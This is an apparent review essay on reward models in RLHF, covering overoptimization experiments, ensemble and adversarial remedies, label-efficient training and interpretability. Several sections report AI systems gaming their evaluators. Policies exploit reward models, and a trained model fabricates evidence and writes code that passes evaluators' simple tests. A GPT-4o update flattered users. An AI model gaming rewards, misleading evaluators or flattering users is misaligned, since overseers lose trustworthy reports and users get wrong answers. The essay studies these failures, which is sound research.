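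They also used the reinforcement-learning curve to estimate how much fresh labels would help. Suppose developers stop at regular intervals, collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and fit a new reward model. If the constants stay the same in every round, k rounds add βd ln k to the final gain. With β = 0.40 and d = 4.5, four rounds would add about 2.5 to a gain of 1.8. That is probably too optimistic, and the researchers say the formula must break down for large k. Still, collecting fresh labels looks more promising in theory than anything else they studied, but it only works while somebody can judge the policy's latest answers.

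### What has carried over so far

The gold reward could equally come from an expert with AI assistants, a panel of models after a debate, or a large automatic test suite, since nothing in the procedure requires it to imitate a person. The experiment measures how far a policy can be optimized against a copy of an evaluator before the original evaluator's scores would fall. Developers will want to know this whenever the original is too slow or expensive to consult on every answer. Christiano pointed out in defending RLHF that assisted human judgment is slower and more expensive than unaided judgment. So the experimental design has a good chance of lasting, even though nobody now needs the values of α and β for models of the GPT-3 generation.

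Other groups have since repeated the experiment with different models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the rise and fall with openly available models, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model fitted to human preferences as the gold evaluator. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found the same pattern with another family of models, and neither study collected new human labels.

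Overoptimization also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model to exploit. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, making the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less so. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods still overoptimize, and that the reinforcement-learning curve describes the result well. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fits about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall. Instead of a gold reward, the study used the share of comparisons that the policy's answers won with GPT-4 as judge. The measured decline therefore did not depend on people, and the finding has already held with a different evaluator and without a reward model.

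Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, brought the original design up to date. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the reward models fitted to its labels have 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how far a developer can safely optimize with a given number of comparisons, something the 2022 paper had left open. Their theory treats the quality of possible answers as random draws from a bell curve with spread σ. The best of m such draws stands roughly σ√(2 ln m) above the average. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, so they cannot help a policy find anything better than the best of those. A policy limited to K nats of divergence can only be so selective either. Together these give a ceiling on the gain of

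σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. It follows that the divergence a developer allows should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The experimental results matched the proof. As the number of comparisons, M, grew from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score rose in line with the square root of ln M, which increases by only 40% over that 500-fold range. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted just as well. The pattern persisted when the researchers added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels. No people supplied labels, and the proof depends only on how many comparisons there are and how noisy they are, not on who made them. However, Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, and they leave tests with human preferences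 and real policy training to future work.

A second test on recent models complicates matters. In 2022, Gao and colleagues guessed that two reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and amount of data, and found weak evidence for this. If true, this would be useful, because held-out error is easy to measure. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) examined a newer kind of reward model, a language model that reads two answers and writes a verdict. Some of these models reasoned in writing first, and others gave the verdict immediately. The task was creative writing. The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, with the higher-voted story counted as better, so its judgments are based indirectly on human votes.

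At every size, the reasoning models agreed with the gold evaluator on a fixed set of human-written stories more often than the models that answered immediately. But training on the immediate verdicts produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one of these, with reward model and policy both at 4 billion parameters, the policy trained on immediate verdicts reached a peak gold rating of 961 Elo. The one trained on reasoned verdicts peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by the end. Reward models from partway through their own training sometimes produced better policies than the finished, more accurate versions.

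The two kinds of reward model were also trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the result. A smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive. Still, the result is evidence against ranking reward models by accuracy on a fixed test, and it limits the arithmetic at the start of this inquiry, which used a single number, b, for how well a reward model fits. Which comparisons a reward model gets wrong matters as well as how many, because training moves the policy toward answers that were not in the test. This lesson does not depend on having a human evaluator, and it is a reason to prefer Gao's procedure, which optimizes against a reward model and tracks the gold score, to any shortcut.

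*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives a reason to expect the same pattern from every kind of feedback. They argue that evaluation compresses many qualities people care about into one score, so a sound argument and a fabricated one can score the same. A policy trained hard on that score will then drift toward whichever is easier to produce. They apply this explanation to human feedback, AI feedback and automatic checks, and policies do also learn to game automatic graders. The explanation is plausible, but the survey's evidence for it is only as strong as the experiments it collects.

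### When the evaluator is wrong

All the gold-reward experiments measure fitting error and take the evaluator as correct, so they cannot detect errors in the evaluator itself. If the gold model rewarded confident nonsense, a policy that learned to write it would raise the gold score, and the result would count as a success. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. They mention an early experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to appear to grasp a ball, and they suggest recursive reward modeling as one way to address such errors.

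Coste and Aouad both added random label noise, but this can't stand in for the consistent errors that matter here, because random noise averages out over enough comparisons. To study consistent errors, an experiment needs an evaluator that can be wrong and a separate record of what is right, as in the Google DeepMind work on debate training.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried the same with human evaluators. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to solve programming problems, both tasks with known answers. For the stories, they used reward models fitted to human judgments. For the programs, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so they rewarded the policy for passing each problem's two simplest tests. They chose this reward because they had noticed that their evaluators usually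 checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. People then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

After training, the evaluators approved more of the model's answers, but hardly any more of the answers were right. On items the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose from under half to roughly two-thirds for the stories, and from under a third to almost half for the programs. Reduced effort doesn't explain this, since the evaluators spent as long or slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model had become better at inventing evidence for its answers about stories, and it wrote tangled code that passed the sort of test people tend to write. This finding depends completely on human labels because it measures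 the errors of human evaluators.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on the ICLR Blogposts site, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found problems that make the result harder to trust. The program had cut the stories to about a tenth of their usual length before the policy saw them, so in more than 85% of cases the remaining text did not settle the question. The reward model saw no story. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three set-ups with the full text and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they shortened the stories again, the newer model still did not gain reward while losing accuracy, though it learned little. Wen told them that the reward model's limited view was deliberate, because the people in an earlier study had not seen the full stories either.

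The criticism makes the story results poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which developers would make sure that the policy could find the right answer. It weakens the programming result less, because there the cuts affected only about a third of the problems. Nobody has repeated the part of the study that used human evaluators. The faulty set-up is still informative, because evaluators who have fallen behind would also leave a reward model unable to tell true from false, and training then rewards whatever sounds true. But in the study the policy could not find the truth either. A future policy that knows the right answer may find it easier to give, or may be far better at defending the wrong one, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

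A case from industry raises fewer technical doubts, although the only detailed account comes from the company responsible. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon found that it flattered them, endorsed their doubts and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the release. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which combined with other changes to weaken the main reward signal that had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, which Willison (2025) quoted, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

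OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' response. The trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied on the same kind of judgment that the new reward had trained the model to please. Even a reward model that perfectly predicted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have encouraged the same flattery. The testers who noticed something were judging by a different standard from the one in the reward. The practice of checking a policy against a judgment that played no part in its training carries over to later evaluators, though it requires a second source of judgment that deserves trust.

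### Remedies, and which errors they reach

The most popular remedy for overoptimization is to train several reward models and be wary where they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data, varying only the random starting values and the order of the examples. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement (the variance of the scores times a constant).

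Suppose all five models give a sound answer 1.0, while one model mistakenly gives a flawed answer 4.0 and the other four give it 0.5. The flawed answer has the higher average, 1.2 to 1.0, but the lower minimum, 0.5 to 1.0. Subtracting half the variance lowers its average to 0.22 and leaves the sound answer at 1.0. So the two cautious rules protect the policy from any single model's mistakes in a way that averaging does not.

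The experiments supported this. With a quarter of the labels reversed at random, best-of-n sampling still overoptimized the average, but Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization under either cautious rule, up to 12,500 samples per prompt. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as strong, which lowered quality considerably. These results are more favorable to the KL penalty than the 2022 results, and they suggest that it works best as a supplement to the cautious rules. The extra computation need not be an obstacle, because *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* got similar results whether it used three separate models or one model with three scoring outputs.

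But suppose all five models overrate the flawed answer, each scoring it 4.0. The scores don't differ, so all three rules choose it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that several kinds of reward hacking survived in practice because every member of the ensemble made similar mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the start of their training as language models, and not just in the final stage, but even these did not eliminate the problem. Later designs seek variety in other ways. *UMM-RM* (2025), for example, describes work that combines specialised sub-models inside one reward model, which usually makes scoring slower.

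Ensembles need no more human labels than a single reward model, and they would work just as well on labels from an AI evaluator. But they don't protect against evaluator error, because every model in the ensemble learns from the same evaluator's labels. If people prefer flattery, five models fitted to their choices will all reward flattery.

Another approach searches for a reward model's mistakes before a policy exploits them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents one version, called REFORM. It starts with a policy that writes the kind of answers evaluators prefer. At each word, REFORM steers toward whichever of the policy's most likely continuations the reward model scores lowest. This should produce a good answer that the reward model scores too low. A second policy, trained on reversed preferences, produces bad answers that the reward model scores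 too high. REFORM does this for the 5% of training examples expected to have the most influence, keeps the pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly, and retrains it with the correct ranking.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two datasets of human comparisons between answers, covering helpfulness and harmlessness. It made the reward model more robust, on average, to answers that were padded with extra words or contained repeated or misspelled harmful terms, but slightly less robust to odd capitalization. Accuracy on ordinary examples fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. REFORM enlarged the training data by only about a tenth, whereas a rival method made it eight times as large. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim general robustness, because no search through possible texts can find every failure.

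REFORM required no new human labels. It assumes that a good answer remains good after the steering, which the researchers checked with two commercial AI models. But a policy trained on the original comparisons determines what counts as a good answer. If those comparisons favour flattery, the procedure will find flattering answers that the reward model scores too low and raise their scores. It corrects the reward model's departures from its evaluator, including any that were improvements. The search is likely to be useful for longer, because it works on any reward model whose scores can guide the choice of words, and a developer could give the doubtful cases to a better evaluator if one were available. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest further human labelling of such cases.

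Only one of the results here covers the evaluator's mistakes as well as the reward model's. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as true quality plus an error, which includes every source of difference between the two, from thin data to human bias. It shows that whether a KL penalty can prevent overoptimization depends on how rare very large errors are. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, the chance of an error falls at least exponentially as its size grows, while in a heavy-tailed one it falls more slowly, so extreme errors are more likely.

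In a heavy-tailed case where the chance that an answer's reward is inflated by t or more is 1/t², an error of at least 1,000 occurs once in a million answers. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by 10 with a KL divergence of only about 0.08 nats. If it instead produces errors of a million, it needs them only once in 100,000 answers to get the same average, and the divergence falls to about 0.00015 nats. Average reward can therefore be made arbitrarily high while the policy barely changes and true quality does not improve. In a light-tailed case where the chance is e^−t, any policy that raises average reward by 10 must diverge by at least 10 − ln 11, or about 7.6 nats, so a penalty on divergence can limit the inflation.

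Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for sequences of words with extreme rewards. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from its starting point but gain less than 0.03 points of reward, too little to make the sequences worth exploiting. These tests needed no human labels, but they measured the scores and not the errors, which nobody can isolate without knowing true quality. Light tails also don't guarantee good outcomes, because the proof that they do assumes that errors are unrelated to quality, which Kwa and colleagues say appears to be false in practice.

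The theorem will still hold when evaluators change, because it does not depend on who the evaluator is. It cannot be used to predict whether a future evaluator's errors will have heavy tails, and measuring that would require the ground truth that is missing. Even without knowing, developers can take one precaution that follows from the theorem, which is to cap the reward. A policy then cannot reach a high average through a few rare answers with enormous scores. A cap does not help when an evaluator is wrong by a modest amount on most questions.

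## Does learning from fewer human judgments still matter when AI can supply labels?

Gao and colleagues estimated that collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest answers would do more to reduce overoptimization than any other remedy, but somebody has to make those comparisons. A reinforcement-learning program may need thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to watch and score. To get by with fewer human judgments, researchers start from pretrained models, collect judgments while the policy trains, choose the comparisons most useful for training the reward model, and use AI systems to label the easy cases. But if AI systems can label every case for a few cents each, these savings may no longer be worth much.

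### From a backflip to 65,000 summaries

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. A reward model fitted to the answers scored everything else, so people judged less than 1% of what the policy did. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Another simulated robot learned to do backflips, for which no reward formula existed, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Results on Atari games were mixed even with 5,500 comparisons, and in Qbert the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because such short clips are confusing to judge.

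The timing of the comparisons mattered. When the team collected them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, for instance, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The team also tried to choose useful comparisons by training three reward models and asking people to compare the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing at random.

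Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing, while 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Since the two costs were already similar, they concluded that reducing the number of labels further brought diminishing returns.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to short summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons. The policy and the reward model were both built from pretrained models, which had already learned to write by predicting text, so the comparisons only had to teach them which summaries people prefer. People preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Doubling the reward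 model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 points, more than the roughly 1.1 points gained by doubling the number of comparisons.

However, each label took much longer. The contractors in 2017 answered in three to five seconds, while the summary comparisons took thousands of hours in all, or roughly two minutes or more each. Some of that time went into improving the quality of the labels. In an earlier project, labellers and researchers had different ideas of a good summary, so Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely. Their labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

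### One round of active learning

Active learning uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose which comparisons to send to the evaluator. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) use a language model with 9 billion parameters as the policy. Their reward model produces its usual score, and 100 small networks attached to it each produce another.

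1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every one of the 100 networks estimates the chance that the evaluator would prefer one answer to the other.
3. For each prompt, the algorithm sends the evaluator the pair on which the 100 estimates vary most.
4. The evaluator picks an answer from each pair. The algorithm adjusts the reward model and the small networks to fit these 64 choices.
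5. The policy trains on the updated scores, and the next round begins with its new answers.

The third step looks for pairs of answers on which the networks disagree. Suppose three networks put the chance that answer A wins at 90%, 50% and 10%. A label will show which of them is closest to the truth. If all three put the chance at 50%, they agree that the answers are evenly matched, and one more label adds little information. In one of the study's examples, the prompt asks whether a remark about the water in vegetables is positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative is "positive" and "Neutral."

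Asghari and colleagues' algorithm used fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. Several changes contributed to this gain. Updating the reward model and policy after every batch helped a lot on its own, although earlier methods that did this tended to collapse eventually. The researchers prevented collapse by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. They also tried training the policy directly on the choices, without a reward model, but could not make that competitive. This is modest evidence that reward models will remain part of training where labels are scarce.

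They project from curves fitted to their results that a million labels would be as effective as a billion, a thousandfold gain. That is a long extrapolation, and the earlier studies they review reported gains of two to five times. For the tenfold result, as in the gold-reward experiments, a larger reward model fitted to real human choices supplied the labels and judged the final policies instead of people, so the result provides no evidence about evaluator error.

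*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same group, shows that the rule for choosing pairs matters. Picking the pair the networks disagreed on most worked very well at first but later fell far behind. The researchers suspect that this rule wastes questions on answers already known to be poor. A better rule drew two networks at random and compared the answer each scored highest, so both answers had some chance of being the best. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match what random pairs achieved with 30,000.

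Another way to save labels is to skip the evaluator when the answer seems obvious. In *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), several reward models voted for the best of 20 answers to each prompt. If the votes were split, the prompt went to an expensive evaluator. If the models mostly agreed, they supplied the label themselves. Those labels trained only the policy, because reward models trained on their own labels would gradually drift. On a model with 8 billion parameters, the method used 18,300 labels from the evaluator to match what its closest rival achieved with 27,300, though the researchers ran that comparison only once. In tests on a smaller model, choosing the same share of prompts for the evaluator at random gave worse results. Here too, the evaluator was a reward model.

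*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite. The researchers compared active selection with random pairs on four models of up to 7 billion parameters, and found almost no difference in how often reward models and AI judges, standing in for people, preferred the results. Active selection also made each round take about twenty times as long. They argue that a modern pretrained model needs so little steering that almost any sample of its answers will do. But they tested only one selection rule, which chose pairs with the widest gap in estimated reward. The model already ranks those pairs confidently, so the rule is nearly the reverse of looking for disagreement. The result counts against that rule, and more weakly against active selection in general. None of these studies tested models as large as those that leading laboratories train.

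### The case that cheap labels settle the matter

As Christiano noted in his retrospective, much of the older alignment work matters only if RLHF needs a prohibitive number of judgments. AI labels make a prohibitive number even less likely. In *JudgeLM* (2023), 100,000 judgments by GPT-4 cost about $4,000. At that price, $100,000 buys about 2.5 million labels, far more than any experiment described here used. A developer who can afford millions of labels has little reason to use a method that needs fewer but slows training twentyfold.

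On this view, poor sample efficiency was a real obstacle, but better pretrained models and cheaper labels have removed it, and further work on sample efficiency saves a laboratory some money without making anyone safer. I think that is right for tasks where cheap labels are as good as any others, because using labels efficiently matters only where good ones are expensive.

### What a careful judgment costs

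The price of a judgment depends on how long it takes to make. At 2017 rates, having a person compare two video clips cost less than one cent, which is less than it cost to have GPT-4 compare two answers six years later. Comparing summaries took minutes, and the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment spent about twenty minutes checking each question. *EuroExec* (2026) used experts to assess AI answers to executives' decisions. It warns that such work needs careful rationing, and that repeating it for newer models becomes infeasible once the same experts are no longer available. Scalable oversight would add the time needed to read a debate or check an assistant's critique.

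Suppose a careful judgment costs $200, perhaps for two hours of an expert's time. A budget of $100,000 then buys 500 labels. A method that needs 5,000 labels would cost $1 million, so developers with that budget could not use it to train on careful judgments at all unless it became ten times more efficient. Making each round of computation twenty times slower would hardly matter compared with the cost of the experts.

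Advocates of this research tend not to mention that the gains should be smaller at a few hundred or a few thousand labels, where careful oversight would need them. The published tenfold gains come from replacing 30,000 or 200,000 labels, and both Google DeepMind studies found that the advantage grows with the amount of data. An ensemble also needs some labels before its disagreements mean much. No one has yet shown that 500 labels can replace 5,000.

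Selecting the most informative comparisons may also make the evaluator's job harder. If those comparisons are the most difficult, evaluators will make more mistakes on them, which offsets part of the saving in labels. Simulated evaluators are less consistent when answers are similar in quality, but the simulations leave out errors caused by fatigue or by misunderstanding a proof.

Splitting the labelling between AI and people looks more promising for small budgets. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label all the comparisons, then fitted a reward model to those labels. Labels that the reward model strongly agreed with were usually right. Mistakes were common where it agreed weakly or disagreed, so people checked a selection of those cases. Repeating the process with the corrected labels matched the accuracy of full human labelling on two datasets, with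 6 to 7% of the human effort. If the same share held in the example, 350 careful labels costing $70,000 would replace 5,000, and the AI labels would add about $200.

The method assumes that the language model labels most of the easy cases correctly, so that its mistakes stand out as exceptions. If it consistently made the same mistake, the reward model would learn that mistake and flag the correct labels as suspicious. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a small sample of the confident labels, less than 0.1% of the data. They could also measure how well the method worked because every comparison already had a human label.

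### Random mistakes and shared ones

How many labels a method needs also depends on how often they are wrong. Count a correct choice as +1 and a wrong one as −1. If the evaluator is right with probability a, and each mistake is independent of the others, the labels average 2a − 1. The random scatter in an average of n labels is roughly 1/√n. To keep the signal equally clear against the scatter, the number of labels must grow roughly as

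1/(2a − 1)²

An evaluator who is right 90% of the time has a signal of 0.8, so the method needs about 1.6 times as many labels as it would with a perfect evaluator. At 55%, the signal is 0.1 and the method needs 100 times as many. The table shows these increases for a method that would need 5,000 labels from a perfect evaluator.

| Evaluator right (a) | Labels needed | Cost at 4 cents each | Cost at $200 each |
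|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7,800 | $310 | $1.6 million |
| 0.75 | 20,000 | $800 | $4 million |
| 0.55 | 500,000 | $20,000 | $100 million |

By the same formula, if active learning selected harder comparisons and the evaluator's accuracy fell from 80% to 65% as a result, each label would carry about a quarter as much information. A tenfold saving in labels would then shrink to about 2.5-fold.

In the table, using a nearly useless evaluator at four cents a label costs $20,000, while using an excellent one at $200 a label costs $1.6 million for the same job. If mistakes were independent and random, developers should buy cheap labels in bulk and never pay for an expert. The argument for careful judgment, and for methods that need less of it, therefore depends entirely on evaluators making mistakes that do not average out.

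Raters often make the same mistakes. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The study averaged between five and six ratings per sentence, but the majority was right only 80.6% of the time. Many raters were evidently getting the same sentences wrong, so adding a hundred more would not have helped much.

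AI evaluators also share mistakes. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five of them and found that an answer's style swayed their verdicts far more than the order in which the answers appeared. Three favoured longer answers, one favoured shorter ones and one was neutral. A mixed panel might therefore cancel out some of the length bias, but asking the same evaluator again would not.

Collecting more comparisons from a biased judge cannot reveal the bias. If a judge keeps choosing the longer answer, the data look the same whether longer answers are better or the judge is biased toward length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone cannot distinguish these two cases, and proposes testing the judge against a few trusted labels. Such a test needs far fewer careful judgments than training does. Suppose an AI judge is wrong in 30% of cases where the worse answer is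 the more polished one. A hundred careful labels on such cases would cost $20,000 and usually give an estimated error rate between 21% and 39%. The budget of $100,000 would cover tests for five such suspected biases.

Methods for choosing which comparisons to label can be used with any evaluator. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) suggests that they could reduce the data needed for AI feedback as well as human feedback. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) prove limits on the number of labels. These limits depend on the structure of the problem, not on who supplies the labels. Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too hard for people, and propose applying their algorithm to assisted judgments, such as a person checking an AI system's reasons for preferring one answer.

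But, as with the ensembles used against overoptimization, disagreement does not reveal biases that all the reward models have learned from the same evaluator, so a system like AERO will never send the cases affected by those biases to the expensive evaluator. Developers who use such a system need to collect some of their careful labels on randomly chosen comparisons, including those on which all the reward models agree.

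## What can be learned by looking inside reward models, and will it stay useful?

Examining how a reward model arrives at its scores might reveal biases that a whole panel of such models would share. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) made the basic case for this kind of inspection in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. When a policy behaves badly, developers often can't tell from its behaviour whether the reward was wrong or the training failed to optimize it. Inspecting the reward model helps them distinguish the two, and they can do it before training a policy.

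Michaud and colleagues also expected this advantage to grow. In an example they borrowed from Yudkowsky, a visitor being driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict a single turn but knows where the car will end up. If policies become much more complicated while human goals do not, the reward should become easier to understand than the policy, which would make this kind of research more valuable as evaluators become less able to judge AI. The argument is somewhat weaker now than in 2020, because a modern reward model is itself a language model with billions of parameters.

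A policy also may not adopt the reward as its goal, a problem Leike and colleagues called the reward-result gap. If a reward model gives high scores to honest answers and the policy learns to give them, training may have produced a policy that tries to answer honestly or one that tries to write whatever a grader will like. The two behave alike until the grader is absent or easy to fool, and the reward model is identical in both cases. Inspecting the reward model can reveal a fault in what developers are training for, but finding none tells them little about what the training produced.

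### Changing the input and watching the score

Michaud and colleagues first studied an 11-by-11 grid in which a program earns one point for reaching a goal block. They trained a reward model on the true rewards, so the labels contained no mistakes. Then they computed saliency maps, which mark the parts of the input where a small change would alter the predicted reward most. The true rule compares the goal's position before a move with the program's position after it, but the maps showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the picture after the move.

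The program covers the goal block on reaching it, so the researchers guessed that the model gave a point whenever it detected no goal block. They tested this with pictures that never occur in the game. With the goal deleted, the score was close to 1. With two goals and the program standing on one of them, it was close to 0, and with many goals it was negative.

A policy trained on this wrong reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a grid with two goals. But if the grid had contained an object that destroyed goal blocks, this reward would have led the policy straight to it. The saliency map showed a real fault but not whether it would matter. A related problem is that rewards that look very different can be equivalent. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) converts a learned reward into a simpler equivalent before plotting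 it, which often makes it much easier to understand.

The possible replies to a text prompt can't all be plotted on a small grid, but the one-word replies are few enough to test them all. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and each vocabulary had about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

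Two reward models from the same developer ranked words very differently. One, built on Google's Gemma, gave its highest scores to variants of "love" and its lowest mostly to slurs and words for violence. The other, built on Meta's Llama, ranked "freedom" first and fragments of computer code near the bottom. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, including "homosexuals" in the Llama-based model. The researchers suspect that such words appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of the training data.

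Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. This held in all ten models when the question asked for the best thing ever, and in seven of ten when it asked for the worst. This could be partly because positive words are more common in English. After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the effect remained in only two models for "best" but appeared in eight for "worst". One-word replies are very different from what policies normally write, although a search for longer high-scoring and low-scoring replies found similar patterns.

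### Biases that were there before the labels

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" was systematic. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) put 54 versions of the question to ten reward models and compared the scores of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words concern individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and communion words concern relationships, such as "friends" and "love". On the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The same difference appeared in the underlying language models before any preference training.

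The team then trained its own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. On a dataset of 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. On a second dataset, more comparisons reduced the gap, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models from another developer differed strikingly from each other after more than 630,000, though their training method deliberately preserves part of the original language model.

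Neither agency nor communion is a mistake in itself, but the two reward models learned from the same labels, so the labels can't explain why they differ. Changing the evaluator entirely would not remove this form of fitting error. It also complicates the plan to train on a few hundred expensive, careful judgments. The smallest run used 13,000 comparisons, so nobody knows what happens at 500, but the trend suggests that the language model's existing leanings would matter more. Developers who use few labels therefore have extra reason to check which leanings their reward model started with.

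### Reading the internal state

Altering the input treats the reward model as a sealed box. Other methods open it. Just before it gives a score, a typical reward model has converted the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, its internal state. The last step multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

r = w · h + b

where h is the internal state, w the list of weights and b a constant.

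Probing tests what information h contains. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used answers labelled for six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They kept each reward model fixed and trained a simple classifier to predict the labels from h. Using h from one of the best models, which had 8 billion parameters, the classifier separated harmful from harmless answers with 90.9% accuracy, but correct from incorrect ones with only 72.6%. Adding a third category for partly correct answers lowered accuracy to 51.5%.

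Some of the other figures are suspect. Five reward models all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which could happen if the classifier gave the more common label every time. More convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each to train a policy. For every quality, the correlation between probing accuracy and the policy's later performance was above 0.8.

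They also used probing during training. They grouped known examples by quality and discarded any new answer whose internal state was far from all the groups, on the theory that its score was based on something unidentified. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons against its starting point, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of answers at random.

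Probing requires researchers to choose the qualities in advance, while a sparse autoencoder, a second network, produces its own list. It learns to rebuild the reward model's internal state as a sum of a few features drawn from a very large collection, and researchers try to name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Because the reward model's final step is only multiplication and addition, researchers can easily calculate each feature's share of an answer's score by multiplying the feature's strength in that answer by its fixed alignment with the weights w.

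Suppose a feature that responds to agreement with the user has a strength of 1.5 and an alignment of 0.8, so it adds 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 points to an answer's reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer with this advantage and no other difference would have a 77% chance of winning the comparison. A developer who saw that figure would want to know why agreement raised the reward so much.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds an autoencoder into the reward model so that every score can be traced to a small number of features. *SAFER* (2025) applies an autoencoder to an existing reward model, identifies safety-related features, and tests them by using them to corrupt or clean the preference data.

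A feature's share of the score is still not the same as its influence. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the two for the 64 main components of two open reward models. It measured influence by copying a component's activity from one answer into the calculation for another and recording how far the score moved. In one example, the last layers added the most to the score, but replacing their activity barely changed it, while replacing the first layer's activity changed it enormously. Across the tests, the rankings by share and by influence had no useful correlation (−0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other). The tests used only one pair of answers for each of three qualities, so the exact figures mean little, but the results are enough to show that the largest contributions can't be assumed to be causes.

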